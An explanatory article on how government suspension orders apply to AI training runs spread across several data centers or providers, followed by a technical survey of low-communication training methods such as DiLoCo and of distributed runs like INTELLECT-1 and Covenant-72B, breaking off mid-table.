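# Training Spread Across Several Providers and Government Orders to Suspend It

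## What is a suspension order, and why does it matter where a model is trained?

A suspension order is a binding instruction from a government or a court to stop training, running or offering an AI model, for a set time or until someone meets stated conditions. The order has to reach people who can carry it out. Large AI models are trained in data centers full of specialized chips, and each data center has an owner, often a tenant, and an address in some country. When a company trains a model in a single data center of its own, it hardly matters whether an order names the company, the model or the building. But some companies now spread the training of a model over several data centers, and many rent them from other firms. Everyone named in an order can then comply fully while the training continues elsewhere.

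### Training runs and how people measure them

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The software feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. A training run is all of this computation for one model. Most of it is pre-training, the stage in which the model picks up general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. Later refinements, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, take far less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) cites an estimate of under 1% of the original training cost.

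The software also periodically saves a checkpoint, a large file containing the weights and the training state needed to resume the run. Anyone who has this file can continue the run in another building, so switching off the machines does not by itself undo the training.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare a run's size to the distance a car has traveled, which can't be calculated from its speed alone. They also warn that there is no agreement on which operations to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

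No single chip could finish a large run in a useful time, so developers use clusters, which are thousands of chips joined by a fast network to work as one machine. The research organization Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data center in the world. Clusters contain different makes of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because a chip's real usefulness depends on the job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million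 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-4. It lists an H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chip achieves 30% of that in practice. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 39 days. Three groups of roughly 6,700 chips in three different cities would take just as long if they lost no time exchanging results. The time lost to these exchanges used to be a decisive reason to train in one building, but newer methods, in which distant groups exchange results only rarely, have begun to weaken that reason.

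### The three parts of an order

What a suspension order stops depends on whom it addresses, what it covers and what it requires. It may address the developer or a provider, meaning a company or person that owns or rents out the computers. It may cover a facility, a customer's account, a training run or a model. It may require the recipient to stop computing, cut off a customer, withdraw a model from users or keep the checkpoints, and it may set a time limit or conditions for starting again.

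On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce ordered a developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying while it challenged the order. The order therefore affected more people than it covered. It also concerned finished models, and stopping people from using a model is different from stopping its training.

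*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on halting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through other software), gives a fuller list of what an order should specify: the activity to stop, the reasons, a short period after which the order lapses unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and the conditions for resuming. Its point that no single party controls all the places where a stop has to happen also applies to training.

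### One order, three clouds

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100-equivalents from each of three cloud companies, A, B and C, and trains one model across all 30,000. A regulator learns of the work at A and orders A to close the developer's account, which A does within the hour. The developer still has 20,000 chips at B and C, and training continues if it has built the run to survive the loss of a site. Nobody has broken a rule, because A complied and neither the developer nor the other two companies received an order.

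A also could not have told the regulator much about the rest. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a provider's billing and usage records cover only its own machines, and that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several others.

Changing the parts of the order changes what it leaves running:

| Addressee | Coverage | Requirement | What can lawfully go on |
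|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | The developer's account at A | Close it | Training at B and C, and at any fourth cloud the developer signs up with |
| Cloud A | The whole training run | Stop it | Training at B and C, which A has no power to stop |
| The developer | The facility at A | Stop work there | Training at B and C, with A's share of the work moved to them |
| The developer | This training run | Stop it for 90 days | A new run that starts from the last checkpoint, unless the order defines "run" to include it |
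| The developer | The model and anything built from its weights | Stop training and keep all checkpoints where they are | Nothing, if the government can compel the developer |

A drafter could most easily miss the case in the second row. The order's coverage is right, but the order still fails because it requires one company to do something that two others partly control.

The example is invented, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, as of 2026, do rely predominantly on computing power rented from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This isn't evidence that either has spread a single training run over several providers, because a developer can rent from five firms and still train each model with only one of them.

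### Why regulators took hold of the chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and therefore hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that the U.S. government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them easier to govern. Chips can be detected, people can be denied access to them, their quantity can be measured, and they come from a concentrated supply chain.

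Large AI clusters are detectable because of their bulk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a large allocation of power. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images of a data center do not show which model is inside. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can decide who uses it and can unplug it as a last resort. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, which nobody can do with talent. Chip production was concentrated when Sastry and colleagues wrote, with TSMC making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips on lithography machines that only ASML sold. Ownership of the finished chips has also become concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's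 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

These properties make a shutdown seem feasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats a last-resort shutdown as technically fairly simple, provided the AI systems are contained in data centers.

Splitting a run weakens some of these properties much more than others. Sastry and colleagues themselves worried about detectability. They wrote that if training methods came to need less communication, several smaller data centers could host a run of the same size, and regulators would find it harder to tell which data centers were capable of large runs. Two years later, Ansari calls the assumption of centralized, identifiable sites "increasingly fragile". I would be cautious about applying this argument to the largest models.

 

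If a run on 100,000 chips is split evenly among three sites, each site still draws more than 40 megawatts, making it too large to overlook. But the regulator can no longer infer the size of the run from the size of one building.

Each provider can exclude the developer from its own chips, but not from the other chips used in the run. The run is also harder to quantify, because each provider can measure its own share but someone has to add the shares up. The American reporting rule of 2023, since revoked, defined clusters in a way that missed this. It counted a cluster only if it was housed in a single data center and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Three sites with 40,000 H100s each would together have passed that threshold, but each alone would have fallen well short.

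New methods of distributed and decentralised training barely change how concentrated compute is. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) stress in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. The same few makers still supply the chips, and the companies with the most chips keep their lead.

### Centralized, distributed, decentralized

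So far the example has had one developer in charge of everything, but a training run can involve several parties. Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by how many locations the computers are in and how many parties contribute them.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is their example of centralized training, in which one party trains a model in one location. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers, though the distances between them are not public. For decentralized training, they use INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the startup Prime Intellect, which was trained by many contributors with chips on different continents. They put a question mark for the remaining combination, many parties with their computers in one place.

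Kryś and colleagues also distinguish training runs by who coordinates them. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates physically distant pools of compute. In decentralized training, a community provides the compute and no central entity coordinates it. INTELLECT-1 fits the community part of that definition better than the part about coordination, because Kryś and colleagues observed in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. Some central element remained, either a server that combined the updates or an organization that assigned the work. For a suspension order, the presence of a coordinator matters more than the number of contributors, since a run with a thousand volunteers and one coordinator still has somebody who can receive the order.

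Companies distribute their training runs mainly because it is easier to find enough electricity in several places than in one. The largest runs already need well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts. The people behind decentralized projects want a counterweight to those companies, with models that contributors own collectively.

### What goes wrong when the terms blur

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" inconsistently. "Distributed training" once meant training on more than one chip, which is now how every large model is trained. Sastry and colleagues use "decentralized" for a single run split across several data centers, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. Ansari, who wrote later and cites them, lists the lack of an off switch in peer-to-peer networks among the challenges of "distributed training".

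How training is distributed affects whom the government must order to stop. OpenAI could have stopped training GPT-4.5 at every site, so an order to OpenAI would not have needed to list the sites. Spreading training across several providers defeats an order to one provider, but not an order to the developer, as long as the government can compel that developer. In the peer-to-peer network that decentralized projects aim for, the computers themselves admit newcomers, reassign work and combine results. An order to one contributor then removes only that contributor, and another may take its place.

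A legislator who hears that distributed training cannot be stopped may give up on orders against large companies, where they have the best chance of working. One who has seen a company halt a run across five sites may expect a letter to stop a network of volunteers too. A ban on multi-site training aimed at anonymous networks would mostly affect firms that split their runs because the local grid could not supply enough power. More is at stake in distributed training at present. Kryś and colleagues place frontier models in that group, while the decentralized models they describe were far smaller and did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. They are unsure how far that gap will close.

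## How can one model be trained on computers that are far apart?

In the standard way of training a model, the chips exchange results several times a second, but distant sites can train one together with less communication. Some methods let separate copies of the model train alone for a while and then combine them. Others reduce the amount of data the copies send, or split the model into pieces and give each site one. These methods usually produce a slightly worse model for the same amount of computation, and the loss in quality grows with the number of copies.

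### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The standard method is data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a full working copy of the model, a replica, and each works through its own share of every batch of data. For each weight, a replica calculates a gradient, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved a little. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. With K replicas, weights θ, gradients g and a learning rate η that sets the size of the adjustment, one step is:

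θ (new) = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Every replica starts from the same weights and applies the same average, so all of them are identical after each step. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Real runs replace the plain subtraction with a more elaborate rule, usually AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight, but the exchange between replicas stays the same.

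There is one gradient for every weight, and all of them have to cross the network at every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts the interval between exchanges at a few hundred milliseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchanges would take over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps), using the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per gradient, sending one set and receiving the average comes to 43 trillion bits, which would take about eight days per step at 60 Mbps, or about 5,000 years for the whole run.

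The connections between one company's data centers are much faster than that, but still too slow for data parallelism. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which the same 671-billion-weight model needed a link of about 324 gigabits per second (Gbps) just to keep the chips computing half the time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 100 Gbps as typical for the data-center machines in earlier experiments, and 50 Mbps to 1 Gbps for consumer networks.

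### DiLoCo, step by step

One remedy is to let each replica take many steps alone and average the weights only occasionally. This is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the plain subtraction rule above. In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that on convex problems, those whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl, K workers that rarely average make as much progress per gradient as K workers that average at every step. The proof allows the gap between exchanges to grow only in proportion to √(T/(K × b)), where T is the number of steps and b is the number of examples per worker at each step, so with four times as many workers, the permitted gap is half as long. Neural networks are not convex, so the result is only a guide for them, but experiments on language models show the same tradeoff between the number of workers and the length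 of the gap.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the version that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind built for language models. One round goes as follows:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Replica i trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, and ends with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. It subtracts the starting weights to get its total change: Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
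4. The k replicas exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k) / k.
5. An "outer" update moves the shared weights, using a running total v of earlier changes: v (new) = μ × v + Δ, and then θ (new) = θ + η × (Δ + μ × v (new)).
6. Every replica receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

The running total is called momentum. The factor μ makes older changes count for less, and η is now the learning rate of the outer update. Douillard and colleagues chose μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

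For example, suppose two replicas start with the same weight of 1.00. After H steps one replica has moved it to 1.10 and the other to 1.06, so the average change is 0.08. In the first round v is also 0.08, and the update is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. The shared weight becomes 1.106, slightly higher than in either replica. If the average change is 0.08 again in the next round, v grows to 0.152 and the weight moves by about 0.152, so repeated changes in the same direction produce larger updates.

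When Douillard and colleagues replaced the outer update, which uses momentum, with simple averaging, the model did clearly worse. Theory lags behind practice here. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer update treats the average change Δ as a gradient, although Δ is generally not the gradient of any function.

For the main test, Douillard and colleagues started with a 150-million-weight model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. Eight replicas then each trained for 64,000 more steps, synchronizing every 500. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, and data parallelism with the same data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. A single machine taking eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

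The same experiments already showed a limit on how many replicas are useful. Going from 8 replicas to 64, each doing as much work as before, took eight times the computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### How much less data has to travel

In a model with 10 billion weights, a full set of 32-bit (4-byte) gradients takes up 40 gigabytes (GB), so data parallelism sends 4,000 GB per replica over 100 steps. Under DiLoCo with H = 100, each replica sends one 40 GB set of changes in that time, which is 100 times less. If the software also rounds each change to 8 bits, the set shrinks to 10 GB, which is 400 times less than data parallelism sends.

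Whether 10 GB is small enough depends on the speed of the connection. Sending it takes 8 seconds at 10 Gbps and about 22 minutes at 60 Mbps. Charles and colleagues estimate that a model of this size needs 0.8 seconds per step on data-center hardware, so 100 steps take about 80 seconds. A company with 10 Gbps between its sites would lose little time. A volunteer with equally fast chips and a home connection would spend nearly all the time waiting, though with slower chips the wait would be a smaller share of the total. In INTELLECT-1, which is the same size and used the same two settings, contributors computed for about 38 minutes and then spent about 7 minutes exchanging data.

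In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, the 671-billion-weight model requires a bandwidth of 4.3 Gbps at H = 100 and 1.7 Gbps at H = 300, again to keep the chips busy half the time. Links between data centers can easily provide either, but even 1.7 Gbps is about 28 times the home upload speed that Epoch AI assumes.

Raising H further saves more traffic, but it can hurt the model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, at the startup Pluralis Research, trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on eight replicas and simulated how busy the chips would be over a 100 Mbps link:

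| Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent computing | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (data parallelism) | 1% | 17.53 |
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

This is a far steeper decline than Douillard and colleagues saw, with perplexity only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate infrequent synchronization better than smaller ones, but the Pluralis team found the opposite.

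Differences in set-up could account for much of this. The Pluralis experiment trained on ten billion tokens, which took only about 19,000 steps, so replicas that synchronized every 1,000 steps did so about 19 times, starting from an untrained model. Charles and colleagues tested H only up to 300 and also tuned the outer learning rate, which they found should rise with H, while the Pluralis team kept it at 0.7 throughout. Across these studies, synchronizing about every 100 steps looks fairly safe, but synchronizing every 1,000 steps does not, at least in a short run.

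### Smaller updates, sent in the background

Rounding numbers to fewer bits is called quantization. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and going to 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Some researchers have tried single-bit updates, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown that they work at scale.

Sparsification means sending only some of the changes, either the largest or a random selection. Both techniques discard information, and the usual fix is error feedback, in which each replica stores the difference between what it calculated and what it sent and adds that to its next update. Suppose the software sends only changes larger than 0.25, and one weight's change is 0.1 in every round. This weight would never move without error feedback, but with it the total reaches 0.3 in the third round and the software sends it.

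SparseLoCo combines all of this with DiLoCo. Epoch AI estimates that sending only 25% of the changes, as 4-bit numbers, would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 to be trained over the same connections. In the example above, the 10 GB update would shrink to 1.25 GB, which takes under three minutes to send at 60 Mbps. The actual saving is somewhat smaller because each replica must also send the positions of the numbers it selected.

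Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, compressed the momentum. Each replica splits it into frequency components, much as image compression does, sends only the strongest ones and lets the rest accumulate locally. They report up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo, with perplexity 2.5% higher, and about 3,000 times less than data parallelism, with perplexity 6% higher. However, the volumes they list for four machines, 141 GB for DiLoCo and 16.8 GB for their method, differ by only about eight times. Their language model had only three layers, so the result is weak evidence of how large models would respond.

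Another weakness of DiLoCo is that the chips sit idle while it sends all its traffic in a burst. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into subsets and synchronizing them at different times, while training continues on the whole model. The replica trains for a few more steps before each average arrives, so the software blends the slightly outdated average with the replica's current weights. According to Epoch AI, Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about 100 times less bandwidth than data parallelism.

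Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues overlap training and averaging differently. Each replica applies its own latest change immediately and keeps training while the averaging of all replicas' weights runs in the background. The average takes effect at the end of the next round, so the replicas begin each round from slightly different weights. In their simulation at 200 Mbps, with exchanges every 100 steps, the chips were busy 100% of the time, compared with 53% under DiLoCo, and training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks instead of 29. After 30 billion tokens, perplexity was worse, at 15.91 compared with 15.52 for DiLoCo.

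Even so, the original DiLoCo assumes that all sites run at the same speed, and a slow or missing site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness.

### Cutting up the model instead of the data

All the methods so far require every site to hold the whole model, which rules out computers with little memory. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by dividing the model's layers among the sites. One site runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the site with the next few, and so on. The gradients then travel back along the same path. No site holds all the weights, so a complete checkpoint exists only if someone collects the pieces.

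Unlike DiLoCo, this approach sends data over every link at every step. Suppose the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, and a batch contains 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. The activations crossing one link then come to about 4.3 GB per step, and the gradients coming back are the same size. That is unworkable over a slow connection without some further technique.

Using bigger models can help. The 2023 paper on SWARM, a system that runs pipelines over unreliable machines with slow links, describes a "square-cube law". When the width of a model doubles, the traffic between layers also doubles, but the computation inside the layers roughly quadruples. Each site spends longer computing for every gigabyte it sends, so the link matters less. In data parallelism, by contrast, a bigger model means a bigger update to send.

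Pluralis's Protocol Models compress the activations at each cut into a set of numbers up to 100 times smaller, and the model learns under that restriction from the start. At 100 times smaller, the 4.3 GB in the example would become 43 MB, which takes about six seconds to send at 60 Mbps. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-weight model this way. Some other groups instead take a mixture-of-experts model and place its "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens, on different machines.

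### Reinforcement learning at a distance

After pre-training, developers increasingly refine models through reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, and each attempt can run on a separate machine that doesn't need to contact the others.

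Asynchronous reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement that the machines generating attempts receive new weights after every update. They keep generating with a version that is often two to five updates old while a newer one downloads. The attempts they send back are text files, which are small compared with a set of weights. Epoch AI describes one such run, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights.

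This makes reinforcement learning easier to spread widely than pre-training, but reinforcement learning still needs a finished pre-trained model to start from. In the arrangement Epoch AI describes, the generating machines are scattered, but the weight updates happen on a separate, much smaller group of computers.

### What distance costs in quality

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic study of the price. They trained models of between 35 million and 10 billion weights, always on 20 tokens per weight, with replicas synchronizing every 30 steps. They then compared the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, with that of data parallelism on the same budget. (Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the loss, so a small percentage difference in loss looks larger in perplexity.) In the table, a minus sign means that DiLoCo did better:

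| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every model size, apparently because the occasional momentum step helps even when there is nothing to average. The penalty for using several replicas grows with their number and shrinks as the model gets bigger.

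Epoch AI concludes that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data gives nearly the same answer. In it, loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of weights and M the number of replicas. Eight replicas raise the loss by 2.4%, because 8^0.0116 is 1.024. To offset this, the model has to be about 28% larger. The training data grows along with the model, so the computation rises by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6.

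The penalty is much smaller for a company with a handful of data centers. At 10 billion weights, four replicas came within 0.3% of data parallelism, a gap equivalent to about 6% more computation by the same conversion. A firm that cannot find enough electricity in one place would probably accept that readily.

For a network of volunteers, the estimate is far worse and much less certain. Epoch AI suggests, with the caveat "naively", that 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralized run. This assumes that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. However, in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 178 million weights on up to 128 replicas and found that later increases raised the loss more than early ones. The loss rose by 2.8% from one replica to 8, and by another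 8.3% from 8 to 64. If that pattern held for large models, six times would be too low.

The gap may be smaller in a larger run. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so at 128 replicas each one processed only about two passages of text per step. A larger run would use a larger batch. The gap also shrank with model size. At 64 replicas, DiLoCo was 10.9% behind data parallelism with 178 million weights and 8.7% behind with 512 million.

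At eight replicas the studies agree closely, even though they used different data. Horoi and colleagues measured a loss 2.4% higher than data parallelism's at 178 million weights, and Charles and colleagues measured 2.3% at 180 million. The Pluralis team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and reported perplexities after 30 billion tokens of 15.52 for DiLoCo and 14.85 for data parallelism, which means DiLoCo's loss was about 1.6% higher. The nearest figure in the scaling study is 1.3%.

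Horoi and colleagues also reduced the penalty with a method called IsoLoCo. When many replicas average their changes, a few directions of change tend to dominate the result. IsoLoCo splits the averaged change into its directions and gives them all equal strength before the momentum step. At 128 replicas this cut the loss from 16.5% to 9.7% above that of data parallelism, and with four replicas or fewer IsoLoCo beat data parallelism. Replacing AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the directions inside each replica, also helps, and combining Muon with IsoLoCo works best with 32 replicas or more. With eight replicas, the advantage over DiLoCo narrowed to 1.2% at one billion weights, the largest model they tried.

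A similar loss does not guarantee an equally useful model. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the method and trained a model across two continents and four countries, but warned that it is effective only "in specific scenarios". In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues pre-trained a 550-million-weight model on eight replicas, synchronizing every 100 steps, and then fine-tuned it for conversation. Its combined score on chat tasks was 0.016, against 0.119 for the model they had trained normally. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. Switching back to ordinary training for fine-tuning did not repair the damage, and Acker and colleagues suspect that the replicas had developed incompatible internal representations.

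This result comes from one small model, and something in the set-up may have gone wrong before the fine-tuning. The gap in pre-training loss was 0.15 to 0.20, three or four times the roughly 0.045 that Charles and colleagues found at the same size with eight replicas. Different data and more frequent synchronization could explain some of that difference, but perhaps not all of it. Charles and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks without fine-tuning them, so their study can't rule the problem out. The best evidence against a general collapse comes from INTELLECT-1, which Epoch AI rates level with a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of computation.

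## Which models have been trained this way, and at what scale?

Individual companies have trained some of the world's largest models across several of their own data centers. Runs on contributed computers have produced much smaller models. The most capable of these, Covenant-72B, took a little over half as much computation as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. The methods also differ, because a large company can pay for fast fiber between its sites and then train in the ordinary way.

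### Runs under one company

OpenAI has said little about its multi-site training run for GPT-4.5. In 2023, Google disclosed a little more about Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. It trained the model on chips in several data centers and reported that the network between them was fast enough for copies of the model to exchange results at every training step. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company has released the weights or the training logs.

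Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3 is weak evidence of multi-site training. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) treats it as a lesson in decentralized training within one organization, because Meta used interconnected clusters and a scheduler that covers its data centers worldwide. But such a scheduler can also send a whole job to one data center, and the 16,000 H100s that Meta used would fit in one.

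Companies are building the hardware for larger multi-site runs. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that Microsoft and Google, among others, were building linked data centers of about a gigawatt each. Google has since introduced Virgo, a network meant to make a campus of buildings work as a single system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, Cisco and Marvell are also developing routers, chips and optical links to join clusters in different regions.

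A 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov examined how far a company could scale up distributed training. As Rahman (2026) summarizes it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, their example is a 10-gigawatt system of 23 large data centers joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. They concluded that such a system is technically feasible and would let a developer get around the limits of local power grids. Each site would draw about 435 megawatts on average, enough to run some 350,000 H100s (not counting cooling), so none of the 23 would be easy to hide. The study is not evidence that anyone has trained a model on this scale.

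In October 2026 the infrastructure company WhiteFibre began offering two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Another company, QTS, runs the buildings, and a third, Zayo, supplies the 12 strands of fiber that link them. WhiteFibre claims a bandwidth of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. The claimed delay is plausible, since light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber and would need at least 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip. The claimed bandwidth is about 400 times what Charles and colleagues' simulation required for ordinary training of a 671-billion-weight model, so a customer would not need DiLoCo. Lagonsin names no model trained on the cluster, and all the performance figures come from WhiteFibre.

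### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from October 10 to November 22, 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the run in far more detail than any large company has given. The model has 10 billion weights and follows the design of Llama 3. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens, about three quarters from filtered web pages and the rest from code and mathematics.

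Thirty contributors lent computers, and Prime Intellect decided who could take part. Some were companies, such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, and others are listed in the acknowledgments only by their online handles. Each node was a server with eight H100 chips, and at most 14 nodes, or 112 chips, ran at once. The nodes were in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

The nodes synchronized after every 100 steps, or about 38 minutes of work, and how long the exchange took depended on geography:

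| Location of the nodes | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% |

The long-distance exchanges were also erratic, and some took twice as long as the median. Part of the delay came from the private network Prime Intellect used to connect the nodes, which was slower between continents than the ordinary internet.

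Prime Intellect's software coordinated the run centrally. Every node sent a signal to a master list every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent nothing for six seconds. A node leaving on purpose could send notice and drop out immediately. Another program kept measuring the connections and arranged the nodes in a ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible.

Joining was slower than leaving. A new node had to copy the weights and training state from a node already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and all the other nodes paused during the copy. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting the other nodes keep training, but the new nodes' error jumped slightly in their first steps. The team accepted the pause because a node joined only every few days.

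The run started with four nodes and grew to 14. Training continued when single nodes joined or left, but when four of the 12 active nodes dropped out at once, it became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint. Because the team didn't know how many computers it would get, it held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only over the last fifth, so it could choose the total number of tokens late.

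INTELLECT-1 performs respectably for its size. The closest comparisons are Meta's first LLaMA models, which also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between the 7-billion-weight LLaMA at 35.1% and the 13-billion-weight one at 46.9%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 72.3%, below the smaller LLaMA's 78.2% and the larger one's 81.1%. Meta's models date from 2023, and Prime Intellect could use better-filtered text from 2024, so the comparison probably understates how much training across distant sites hurt the model's performance.

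Fine-tuning also worked for INTELLECT-1, whereas a model trained with DiLoCo in Acker and colleagues' small experiment failed at chat. INTELLECT-1's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 8.1% to 38.6%. The fine-tuning data included outputs of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which helped. Jaghouar and colleagues conclude that decentralized training of frontier models is feasible, but a run on 112 chips is too small to support that claim.

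### Covenant-72B and Consilience

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that was open to anyone with a server of at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Participants signed up through the Bittensor blockchain, which rewards contributors. A scoring program tested the submitted changes and accepted at most 20 contributors per round. On average, 24.4 contributors were active per round and 16.9 were accepted, and at least 70 different participants took part over the whole run.

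Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange results, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. The exchange was short because they used SparseLoCo. Of every 4,096 changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest, each as 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position. That is 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet links, limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These limits don't fit the 70 seconds if they apply to a whole server. One compressed update is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mbps, and downloading the other 19 at 500 Mbps would take about ten minutes. The figures fit if each of the server's eight chips had that much bandwidth, but a participant would then have needed about 4 Gbps of download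 bandwidth, more than nearly any home has.

Lidin and colleagues tested the model against two earlier decentralized ones and several that developers had trained in single clusters. Analysts usually estimate a run's size as six operations per weight per token, two for making the prediction and four for calculating the gradients, and this formula gives the computation in the table below. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. All scores are percentages, and the models saw no worked examples before answering:

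| Model | Trained over | Tokens | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) | Internet | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
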